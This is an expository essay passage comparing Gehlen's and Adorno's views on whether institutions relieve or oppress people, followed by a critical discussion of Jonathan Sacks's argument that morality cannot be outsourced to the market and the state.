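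Gehlen thought that human beings are too unstable to manage without institutions such as law, marriage and property. He said that institutions limit freedom but also protect people from themselves. He and Adorno had lived through four forms of government, three revolutions and two world wars. These upheavals had destroyed many institutions and left people insecure, so Gehlen wanted to conserve what remained. He thought that anyone who hoped to reform a university, for example, should first serve in it for a few decades to learn what was wrong with it.

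Adorno agreed that people seek relief but thought institutions cause much of the distress that makes them seek it. When Gehlen compared people to a child hiding behind its mother's apron, Adorno replied that this mother had driven the child out into the cold. He wanted people to examine institutions critically and replace them with less oppressive ones, even if these gave less relief, but he did not want to abolish all institutions. Gehlen asked whether everyone should have to bear the burden of such fundamental questions. Adorno said yes, because as long as people are spared full responsibility for their lives, their happiness is an illusion that will one day burst. Gehlen answered that it was dangerous to make people dissatisfied with the little they had left.

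Gehlen and Adorno both saw people clinging to institutions. Gehlen explained this by human nature and Adorno by the institutions themselves, but neither offered evidence that could settle the matter. If Adorno was right, people should want less relief where institutions put less pressure on them, but it would be hard to find societies that differ only in that pressure.

Gehlen is more convincing about everyday life. Hardly anyone could work out anew every day who owns what and whose turn it is, and Adorno's demand for full self-determination would exhaust most people. But Gehlen's advice about reform shows what worried Adorno. After 20 years in a university, a lecturer knows far more about its faults but may have stopped minding them. People can accept relief from daily decisions and still question the institutions that provide it, as long as some of them start before they get used to those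 institutions.

### Can people outsource morality?

Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, was closer to Adorno on this point, though far more hopeful. In *Outsourcing Morality*, a passage from his book *Morality*, he writes that modern societies have tried to hand morality over to the market and the state. He thinks this can't work, because morality is "about taking responsibility, not handing it away". He says people can begin to improve the moral climate by thinking about "we" instead of only "I", without waiting for a great leader or a new technology.

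Sacks is wrong if he means that the market and the state can't do moral work. Danish employers report wages more honestly than many taxpayers would, and a state pension feeds people whose neighbours might have forgotten them. If he means that people remain responsible for the arrangements they set up, he is right, but that is a reason to supervise the tax office, not a reason to do without one. His claim is most persuasive about things that only a person can give. Michael Ignatieff's taxes helped to pay his elderly neighbours' pensions, but somebody still had to visit them and ask how they were.
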